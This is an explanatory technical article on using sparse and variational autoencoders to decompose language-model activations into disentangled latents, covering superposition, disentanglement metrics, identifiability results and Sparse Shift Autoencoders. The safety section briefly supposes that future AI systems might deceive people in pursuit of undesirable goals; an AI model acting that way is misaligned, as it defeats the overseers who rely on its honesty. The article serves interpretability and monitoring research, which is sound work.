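# Disentangled sparse latent representations of language model activations for safety interpretability

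## Why activations are decomposed, and into what

A large language model turns text into long vectors of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Much of the information in these vectors never appears in the output, so people who want to check a model for deception or concealed knowledge would like to read the vectors directly. This is difficult because a single number in a vector rarely represents a single property. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) rewrite each vector as a list of latents, each intended to represent one property. Researchers call the latents disentangled when different latents represent different underlying factors, such as a text's language and its sentiment.

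### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that pass information through a channel called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token), and each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

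The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons write to it. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

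The residual stream's coordinates are also arbitrary. If we rotated the stream and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would produce the same outputs. We therefore have no reason to expect any single coordinate, such as coordinate 317, to mean anything.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The coordinates inside an MLP layer, called neurons, do have a special status. The model applies a non-linear function to each one separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so rotating them would change the outputs. It would be convenient if each neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to only one property. Some neurons in vision models are, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models, according to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023),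 in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this is polysemantic, and a monitor that used it to detect Korean would also flag HTTP requests.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each represent a single property from the start, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose four properties A, B, C and D are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

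- If the neuron responds to A alone, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and must guess among three tokens in the rest. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82.
- If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

The muddled neuron predicts better, so training on next-token prediction favours it. That leaves taking the activations of an ordinary model apart after training.

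### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

If neurons are the wrong unit, the usual proposal is directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, with the feature's strength given by the distance along it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an illustration: an input that lies far along the furriness direction is one that the model treats as very furry. When several features are present, the activation is their weighted sum,

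$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its direction. A feature can still depend on the text in as complicated a way as one likes. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

The best-known evidence that networks store features linearly comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Linear probes (small classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates) also recover properties such as sentiment or the state of a board game. One reason to expect linear storage is that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a later layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step.

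*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. Successful probes support the weak form, but decomposing a whole activation into directions assumes something close to the strong form, because a method that finds only directions will miss or break up a feature with any other shape.

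A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$, so a model could store far more features this way. But the overlap causes interference, which makes one active feature look like faint activity in others.

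Three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1 placed 120 degrees apart. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so activating one feature also changes the readings of the other two.

| True strengths | Raw readings | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
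| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two read as −0.5, and the threshold at zero removes this error completely. When two are active at full strength, the readings identify the right pair but show each at half its strength. If one of the pair is much weaker than the other, its reading after the threshold is zero. If all three are active at full strength, they cancel and every reading is zero. How well the arrangement works depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one.

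Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such layouts. They trained a network to compress five synthetic features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. A purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions. For three equally important, equally sparse features, the best layout is the triangle above.

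These were tiny networks trained on data built to be sparse, and the same paper says it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. One of its side results also limits how cleanly activations can be decomposed. When two features always occurred together and the network was short of capacity, it merged them into a single direction, and no later analysis of the activations can separate them.

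The dot product is also a crude way to read feature strengths from an activation. The activation in the second row of the table, produced by strengths of 1, 1 and 0, could also come from 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, or from infinitely many other combinations. If strengths cannot be negative, 1, 1 and 0 is the only one of these combinations in which any feature is zero, so an algorithm that searched for the sparsest combination would recover it exactly.

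Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, derive bounds on the number of dimensions needed to store features under two kinds of decoding. When at most $k$ of $m$ possible features are active at once, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice if any decoding algorithm is allowed. If each feature must be readable with one dot product, $k^2 \log m$ suffice, and they prove that nearly that many are necessary. Interference from the $k$ active features adds up, so each overlap must be about $k$ times smaller than the tolerable error. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must grow as $k^2$. Adding a bias and a threshold to the linear reader does not reduce this requirement much. With either kind of decoding, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the superposition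 hypothesis as a possibility. The bounds leave out constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many features an actual model can store.

Their analysis also distinguishes the best direction for detecting a property from the direction to add to induce it, since the two can differ. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). These directions overlap heavily, but the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly because it is perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and the probe (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly because it is perpendicular to the "cat" direction.

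### Encoder, code and decoder

Nobody hands the researcher the directions, so they have to come from the activations. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input by way of an intermediate code. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used about the simplest form there is, on models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions:

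$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = M^{\top} z.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $M$ is a direction. The encoder measures how far the activation $h$ lies along each direction, adds a bias and sets negative values to zero. The numbers in $z$ are the latents, and together they form the code. The decoder adds up the directions, each weighted by its latent, to give $\hat{h}$. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and $h - \hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error. With the three triangle directions as rows of $M$ and no bias, a single active feature is reconstructed exactly. Two equally strong features are reconstructed at half their length, and the other half of the activation is left in the error.

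Standard autoencoders compress their input into a shorter code. If superposition is real, the code for language model activations has to be longer than the input, because there are more features than dimensions. But a long enough code can reconstruct any activation exactly without explaining anything, by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. This solution needs an active latent for practically every coordinate, so SAE training rules it out by limiting each token to a few active latents, through either a penalty on active latents or a cap on their number. Under this limit, the autoencoder does best with directions that recur across many activations. A VAE is instead constrained through its encoder, which outputs a probability distribution over latents that training keeps close to a chosen prior.

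Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They chose SAEs over stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes, partly because a strong enough algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, much like one of the model's own layers. This simplicity makes it miss some features, but the model could also extract the ones it finds.

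### What safety work wants from a code

One reason to decompose activations is to read a property that the model's output does not show. Cunningham and colleagues cite the risk that future systems might deceive people in pursuit of undesirable goals, and a deceptive answer is meant to look honest. Another reason is to change the property by setting a latent to a different value while the model runs, so that the model's behaviour changes predictably.

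Both of these jobs can be done with simpler tools if the property is known in advance. Given labelled examples, one can train a probe directly on the activations. To change behaviour, one can take the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of texts and add it to the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends starting with these methods. It cites a benchmark for steering a model's output language in which the difference of averages scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart 42.3, though the two methods used different layers, which may explain the gap. However, a direction computed from limited contrasting data can also pick up other factors that happen to co-occur in it (*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, 2026). For example,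 if the deceptive texts are also longer, the "deception" direction will partly represent length.

The stronger argument for a dictionary is that it can help researchers discover problems they haven't thought of. They can't label examples of such problems in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and produces thousands of latents for them to look through.

### Four claims about a latent

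Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active on flattering replies, and a researcher calls it the model's flattery feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues split this kind of statement into four claims, none of which implies the others.

*Recoverability* is the claim that the method has found the true underlying structure. Researchers can test this properly only on synthetic data, where they built the structure themselves, and the results can vary widely with the settings. In one experiment in the survey, an SAE with a fixed number of active latents recovered 98.4% of the known features when that number was 20, and 23.4% when it was 50. No one knows the true underlying structure of a real language model. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats SAE results as direct evidence that trained models use superposition, which seems too quick. An SAE with more latents than dimensions will return more directions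 than dimensions whatever its input, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite tests in which SAEs on randomised models got aggregate interpretability scores similar to those on trained models. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are actually composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

*Semantic interpretability* means that people can state what a latent responds to. Their label for it is a hypothesis, weakly supported by a handful of texts on which the latent is most active. The support is stronger if people can use the label to predict the latent's activity on unseen texts, including texts that almost fit the label. For example, a "flattery" latent should be inactive on an enthusiastic reply that flatters no one. If it is active, it may be responding to exclamation marks instead.

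*Behavioural utility* means success at a stated task, so it varies with the task. Information about which language a text is in helps with controlling the language of a model's replies, but interferes with matching documents across languages in a search engine. A latent can be useful for turning flattery on or off without explaining how flattery normally arises.

That explanation falls under *mechanistic faithfulness*, the claim that the latent is part of the computation the unmodified model performs. Changing a latent can change the output even when this claim is false. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a three-coordinate example based on a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model's output is the sum of the second and third coordinates of its activation. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while input B gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first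 coordinate differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for both inputs, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third.

Now an analyst finds a latent with direction (1, 1, 0) that distinguishes A from B well. The analyst copies the part of A's activation that lies along this direction into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0), and the output rises to 1, as it does for A. Yet the third coordinate, the only one the model was using, is still zero. The edit created a new route to the output by moving a signal from a coordinate that no later computation uses into one that is normally inactive.

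Ablation can also make a latent look unused when the model does use it. If a model reaches the same answer by two routes, ablating a latent on one of them may not change the answer.

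## Deciding what "disentangled" is to mean

In a disentangled code, separate latents represent separate factors. Researchers have defined this precisely in several ways, and a code that meets one definition can fail another. The definitions differ most clearly when factors are correlated. For example, a set of texts might have two yes-or-no factors, whether the user asks about weapons and whether the model refuses.

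| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| User asks about weapons | 45% | 5% |
| User asks about something else | 5% | 45% |

The obvious code for these texts has one latent for the topic and one for refusal.

### Statistically independent latents

Much of the work on VAEs has aimed for statistically independent latents, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. In symbols, the distribution $q(z)$ of codes over the whole dataset should equal the product of the distributions of the single latents. The total correlation measures how far a code is from this:

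$$\mathrm{TC} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{j=1}^{L} q(z_j)\Big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) applies the condition to one latent at a time. It calls a latent fully separable if its mutual information with all the others is zero. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another.

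Independence is appealing because anyone can estimate it without knowing the factors. But the obvious code, with one latent for topic and one for refusal, fails the test because a text's topic predicts refusal correctly 90% of the time. The two latents share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information, where 0.469 bits is the uncertainty about an event with probability 0.1.

A worse code can also have independent latents. This code keeps the topic latent but replaces the refusal latent with a "mismatch" latent, which is active when the model answers a weapons question or refuses a question on another topic. Mismatches make up 10% of the texts on each topic, so the two latents are independent. Together they still determine whether the model refuses. But a monitor for refusals has to combine both latents, and setting the mismatch latent to zero would mean that the model refuses every weapons question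 and answers every other question.

### One factor per latent, one latent per factor

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, compare the code with the factors themselves, which requires data whose factors are known. They train a probe to predict each factor from the whole code, and record the importance of latent $i$ for predicting factor $j$ as entry $R_{ij}$ of a table $R$. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, scale $R$ so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. The method yields three scores, known together as DCI.

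*Disentanglement* (D) is high when each latent matters for only one factor. With $K$ factors, one divides row $i$ of the table by its sum to get shares $P_{ij}$, and then

$$D_i = 1 - H_K(P_i), \qquad H_K(P_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

$H_K$ is the entropy of the shares, which is 0 when one factor has the entire share and 1 when all factors have equal shares. The overall score D averages the $D_i$, weighted by each latent's total importance, so unused latents don't affect it.

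*Completeness* (C) is high when each factor needs only one latent. It applies the same formula to the columns of the table, with logarithms to base $L$, the number of latents:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}.$$

*Informativeness* (I) measures how well the probe predicts the factors. Eastwood and Williams use the prediction error, so lower is better. Eastwood and colleagues use 1 minus the error, so 1 is the best score here too.

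Suppose there are two factors, and a latent has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for them. The entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469, so the latent scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.53. A latent with importances of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 1 and scores 0.

The scores also depend on how many factors and latents are compared, because these counts set the logarithm bases. If a researcher adds eight more factors for which the 0.9–0.1 latent has no importance, its score rises from 0.53 to 0.86. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a factor split evenly between two latents still gets a completeness of 0.93. So a completeness close to 1 means much less for a large SAE than for a VAE with ten latents.

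The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, does without a probe. For each factor $v_j$, it compares the latent that carries the most information about the factor, $z_{(1)}$, with the runner-up, $z_{(2)}$:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_j)-I(z_{(2)};v_j)}{H(v_j)}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(v_j)$ is the factor's entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair yes-or-no factor. The next table scores four codes for two independent factors of this kind, A and B. We assume a probe that is flexible enough to use any information in the code and that divides importance evenly between identical latents.

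| Code | D | C | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for A, one for B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of A, one latent for B | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| One latent with a different value for each combination of A and B, one unused latent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The latents A + B and A − B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MIG behaves more like completeness than disentanglement. A single latent that carries two factors gets a perfect MIG, even though decomposing activations is meant to eliminate such polysemantic units.

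Correlated factors also distort MIG. In the weapons example, the obvious code has a MIG of only 0.47, because the refusal and topic latents each carry 0.53 bits of information about the other's factor. The code with the mismatch latent scores 0.77. DCI ranks the two codes correctly. The obvious code can score 1 on both D and C, while the mismatch code scores below 1 on both because a probe needs both of that code's latents to predict refusal.

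A weakness of DCI is that its scores depend on the choice of probe, so scores from different probes are not comparable. Eastwood and Williams tested it on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot with five known factors (two viewing angles and three colour values). The code of an ordinary VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.67 with a lasso probe (a linear regression that drives unneeded weights to zero) and 0.86 with a random forest (an average of many decision trees).

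The code A + B and A − B also shows why probe accuracy cannot replace D. A linear probe recovers both factors perfectly, so the code's informativeness is 1 even though its disentanglement is 0. Eastwood and colleagues add a score called explicitness (E), which measures how easily a probe can use a code. It is 1 when the simplest probe already reaches the lowest error. On one image dataset with seven factors, explicitness rose from 0.71 for an autoencoder with 7 latents to 0.93 for one with 500, so a larger code can score higher merely because it gives simple probes more inputs.

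### Symmetries and interventions

Higgins, Amos and colleagues, in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), start from the transformations that change the factors. They assume that these form a group, a set of reversible operations that one can carry out one after another, and that the group splits into subgroups $G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$. For pictures of an object, the subgroups could be moves, turns and recolourings. A code is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets two conditions:

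- Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying a matching transformation to the code.
- The code splits into parts $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, where the operations in $G_i$ change $Z_i$ and leave all the other parts as they were.

Under the symmetry definition, a part can have more than one dimension, which matters for a factor such as the direction a teapot faces, because a circle doesn't fit on a line without a break. In the codes that Eastwood and Williams examined, several latents resembled the sine and cosine of that angle. A pair of latents like this can be disentangled under the symmetry definition, but its completeness is below 1. However, the definition requires somebody to choose the subgroups beforehand. This is easy for the operations that turn a teapot, but it is much harder to say which reversible operation makes a text deceptive.

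The interventional definition doesn't use a group, but it still involves changing one thing at a time. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes it as requiring that changing one latent affects only one factor, and vice versa. To test whether changing one factor affects only one latent, a researcher could rewrite a weapons question as a cooking question, keep the model's refusal in place, and check that only the topic latent changes. The correlation between topic and refusal in the dataset doesn't affect this test. The obvious code passes, but the mismatch code fails because changing the topic alone changes both of its latents.

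To test the direction from latent to factor, the researcher sets a latent to a new value, lets the model continue, and checks what changed in the output. RAVEL, a benchmark built on facts about entities such as cities, tests the latents of language models this way. The definition has to allow for one factor causing another. If a weapons topic makes the model refuse, then changing the topic latent should change whether it refuses. Everything that doesn't depend on the topic should stay fixed, but identifying those things takes some knowledge of how the model works.

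### Sparse, orthogonal and monosemantic codes

People often use these words as if they meant disentangled, but each is a different property.

A sparse code has few active latents per input. In the weapons example, the obvious code, with one latent per factor, has one active latent per text on average, since each factor is present in half the texts. A code with three latents, "weapons question refused", "weapons question answered" and "other question refused", has at most one active at a time, and the average falls to 0.55. If the two features add up in the activation, this code reconstructs it just as well. Training for sparsity therefore favours the three-latent code, even though it spreads refusal over two latents. The advantage almost disappears when factors are rare and independent. If each were present in 1% of texts, the average would fall only from 0.02 to 0.0199. A disentangled code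 also need not be sparse, since a latent for text length would be active on every text.

A dictionary is orthogonal if its directions are perpendicular. A code can be disentangled without this property. In the earlier example, probes separate "cat" from "happy" perfectly although their directions overlap. Orthogonality also doesn't guarantee disentanglement. If two perpendicular factor directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the new directions are still perpendicular, but each is an even mixture of both factors.

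Monosemanticity is a property of a single latent and roughly means $D_i = 1$. It doesn't limit how many latents can share a factor. It also depends on which factors one counts. Someone who labels latents by reading the texts that activate them most can count "weapons question refused" as a single property, while someone who wants a refusal monitor would count it as a mixture of two.

Which definition to use depends on the application. A monitor needs high disentanglement, because a latent that also responds to something else causes false alarms, and high informativeness, because otherwise it misses cases. Low completeness is a smaller problem, because the monitor can use several latents. For steering, the interventional definition is the relevant one. An auditor looking for unknown problems can't use DCI or the MIG, because both need labels for the factors. The audit therefore depends on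 whether properties that can be measured without labels, such as independence, are enough to find the factors.

### Why independence cannot find the factors

In the weapons example, requiring independence led to the wrong code because the factors were correlated. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough to identify the right code even if the true factors are independent.

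Their theorem applies to two or more factors $v = (v_1, \dots, v_d)$ whose density is a product, $p(v) = \prod_i p(v_i)$. For any such $v$, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ such that $f(v)$ has the same distribution as $v$, but every component of $f(v)$ depends on every component of $v$ (formally, $\partial f_i/\partial v_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere).

The simplest case is a rotation. Let sentiment $v_1$ and formality $v_2$ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees (and flipping one sign) gives

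$$w_1 = \frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{v_1-v_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both $w_1$ and $w_2$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $v_1$ and $v_2$, which is 0, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. So $w$ has the same distribution as $v$. Yet raising the sentiment by 1 raises both $w_1$ and $w_2$ by 0.71, and both latents get a disentanglement score of 0.

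A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same texts from $w$ as the original decoder does from $v$. Someone who sees only the texts cannot tell whether they were generated from sentiment and formality or from the two mixtures. Any method that works from the texts alone returns the same code in both cases, and that code is entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors. Eastwood and Williams had also noted the rotation problem, and regard D and C as invalid when it arises because the scores then depend on an arbitrary angle.

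The normal distribution is a special case because it looks the same from every angle. If two independent factors were uniformly distributed over the same range, their joint distribution would be a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would give a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent. Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, uses this loss of independence to detect mixing. When the mixing is linear, it can recover independent factors as long as at most one is normal. But the theorem also allows curved maps. One can stretch each axis so that the uniform factors become normal, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The result is again a pair of independent uniform variables, but each mixes the true factors.

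Locatello and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a method can succeed only by making assumptions about the model and the data, and they argue that researchers should state these assumptions openly. They don't think the theorem makes the task impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, covering six VAE methods, six regularisation strengths for each and 50 random seeds. The results did much to lower hopes for VAEs at the time. The random seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Most methods made the latents uncorrelated when sampled from the encoder's distribution, but the means of that distribution, which people use as the code, generally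 became more dependent as regularisation increased. More disentangled codes also didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight datasets and came to the same conclusions. All of this was on images, and every code in the original study had ten latents, so the numbers have little bearing on language models, although the theorem does not depend on the kind of data.

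SAEs partly escape the theorem because their decoder is linear and their latents are sparse, which rules out most rotations. Proofs that sparse coding recovers the true dictionary typically require the dictionary's directions to be close to perpendicular. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, doubt that this holds for related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness. They also cite a 2025 result by O'Neill and colleagues that an SAE's simple encoder cannot always compute the best sparse code, even when the dictionary is recoverable. So although a given SAE may have found the right latents, sparsity does not guarantee this in general, and two training runs may find different latents.

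### Labels that restore identifiability

A model is identifiable if enough data would determine its latents, apart from differences that don't matter, such as their order. Eastwood and colleagues connect this to their scores. If a code has as many latents as there are factors, the simplest probe is linear and the importances are suitably defined, then:

- I = E = 1 means that the code determines the factors up to an invertible linear mixture.
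- D = C = I = 1 means that each latent is a one-to-one function of a single factor.
- D = C = I = E = 1 means that the latents are the factors themselves, up to order and sign.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020), showed that a VAE can become identifiable if each data point comes with an extra observed variable $u$, such as the source of a text. The latents have to be independent once $u$ is known, and their distributions have to change with $u$:

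$$p(h, z \mid u) = p(h \mid z)\prod_{i} p(z_i \mid u).$$

The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose the texts come from emails and product reviews. In emails, sentiment and formality both have a variance of 1, as before. In reviews, sentiment has a variance of 4. The true factors are independent in both sources. The rotated ones are uncorrelated in emails, but in reviews their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent there.

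The general guarantee allows a nonlinear decoder, but for $n$ normally distributed latents whose means and variances both depend on $u$, it requires at least $2n + 1$ values of $u$ with sufficiently different effects. That is 21 values for ten latents and 32,769 for a dictionary of 16,384. If only the means change, the model is identifiable only up to a linear mixture. The decoder must also be one-to-one, so there can't be more latents than the activation has dimensions, which excludes superposition.

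Other assumptions can also make single factors recoverable. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove this for concepts that form a hierarchy with few links between levels, though they tested it on image generators.

### Pairs of texts and Sparse Shift Autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues get the extra information from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not others, without needing to know which ones differ. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in description, colour and texture but have the same shape and object.

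They run both texts through the language model and take the difference between the two activations at the final token, after the last layer. If the activation is a linear function of the concepts, $h = Ac$, every concept that stays the same cancels out:

$$\Delta h = A_V\,\Delta c_V.$$

$V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs, and $A_V$ contains their directions. A Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) then learns to reconstruct $\Delta h$ with a linear encoder and a linear decoder, under a cap on the average number of non-zero latents. In practice, the cap applies to the sum of the latents' absolute values, because a count gives gradient descent nothing to work with. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

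1. The model represents concepts linearly.
2. The directions in $A_V$ are linearly independent. The model may store more concepts than it has dimensions, but the number that vary within pairs can't exceed the number of dimensions.
3. The shifts in the data span all the varying concepts.
4. The shifts are diverse. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change all the others. The sizes of the shifts must also vary continuously.

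Under the first three assumptions and without the cap, the best autoencoder recovers the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture. Each decoder direction could then change every concept in $V$ at once, which would make it useless for steering only one. If the fourth assumption also holds and the cap is set to the true average number of changed concepts, only the order and scale of the latents remain undetermined.

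The proof counts non-zero latents. Suppose a third of the pairs change only gender, a third change only language, and a third change both. The true code has (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 non-zero latents on average. If we rotate it by 45 degrees, a change in gender or language alone activates both latents, and so does almost any change in both. The average rises to 2, which exceeds the cap. Under these assumptions, every mixture exceeds the cap.

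Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each concept with a different latent to maximize the correlations, then averages them. The comparison includes an SAE from the public Gemma Scope collection and a linear probe trained with labels.

| Pairs differ in | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Labelled probe |
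|---|---|---|---|
| English or French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French, or English to German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE beats the SAE in every row, but most of the margins are small. The exception is French and German, the case that the researchers built to have correlated concepts. On that case in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the SSAE scored 0.71, barely above a public SAE's 0.70, although SAEs that the researchers trained themselves scored 0.55 or less. For sycophancy on Pythia-70M, the SSAE came last among the unsupervised methods, with 0.43. The labelled probe wins on all four real datasets in both models, and by a wide margin on sycophancy.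 So anyone who has labels for sycophancy has little reason to use an SSAE to detect it.

Several of the datasets also can't test disentanglement very well. Only one concept varies in the English and French pairs and in the TruthfulQA pairs, so there is no second concept to separate it from. The two datasets designed to vary two concepts consist of single words and have only about 100 to 200 samples.

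The MCC also depends on the code size, or number of latents. The theory assumes one latent per varying concept, but nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text. When the researchers used more latents than varying concepts, the MCC fell from 0.99 to 0.76 for English and French and from 0.93 to 0.69 for TruthfulQA. Steering by adding a learned direction nevertheless brought the activation closer to that of the target text than it had with fewer latents, so a lower MCC doesn't necessarily make a code worse for steering.

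The assumption that shift sizes are continuous is doubtful for yes-or-no concepts. If gender and language can each shift by only one fixed amount, and 80% of pairs change both, 10% change only gender and 10% change only language, the true code has 1.8 non-zero latents on average. The rotated code has 1.2, because a double shift now activates only one latent, so the cap would favour the wrong code. The proof also holds under a weaker, more technical condition, but this example would violate any condition that guarantees recovery.

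Diversity depends on which texts the researcher collects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of text pairs in which sentiment and topic always change together. An SSAE trained on these pairs would find one latent for the combination. To separate the two, a researcher would need pairs in which only one changes.

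## Training a variational autoencoder on activations

Training a variational autoencoder (VAE) keeps the encoder's distribution over latents close to a chosen prior. The usual prior favours independent latents but not sparse ones, so a sparse code requires a different prior or another constraint.

### From the prior to the loss

A VAE rests on an assumption about how activations arise. Each one starts as a random code $z$ from the prior, usually the standard normal distribution $\mathcal N(0, I)$, under which the latents are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder turns the code into an activation, and noise of variance $\gamma$ accounts for whatever the decoder misses:

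$$p(h \mid z) = \mathcal N(Wz + b,\ \gamma I).$$

The columns of $W$ are the dictionary. The obvious way to fit this model is to maximise $p(h)$, the probability of the observed activations, but calculating that generally means integrating over every possible code. The encoder provides a way round this. For each activation it outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent, which together define a distribution $q(z \mid h)$. Whatever the encoder outputs,

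$$\log p(h) = \mathbb E_q[\log p(h \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid h)\,\|\,p(z \mid h)\big).$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the other two form a lower bound on $\log p(h)$, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Training maximises the bound. With the sign flipped, the constants dropped and a weight $\beta$ added, this gives the loss

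$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\mathbb E_q\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \beta \sum_j \tfrac12\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the KL term. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ELBO itself.

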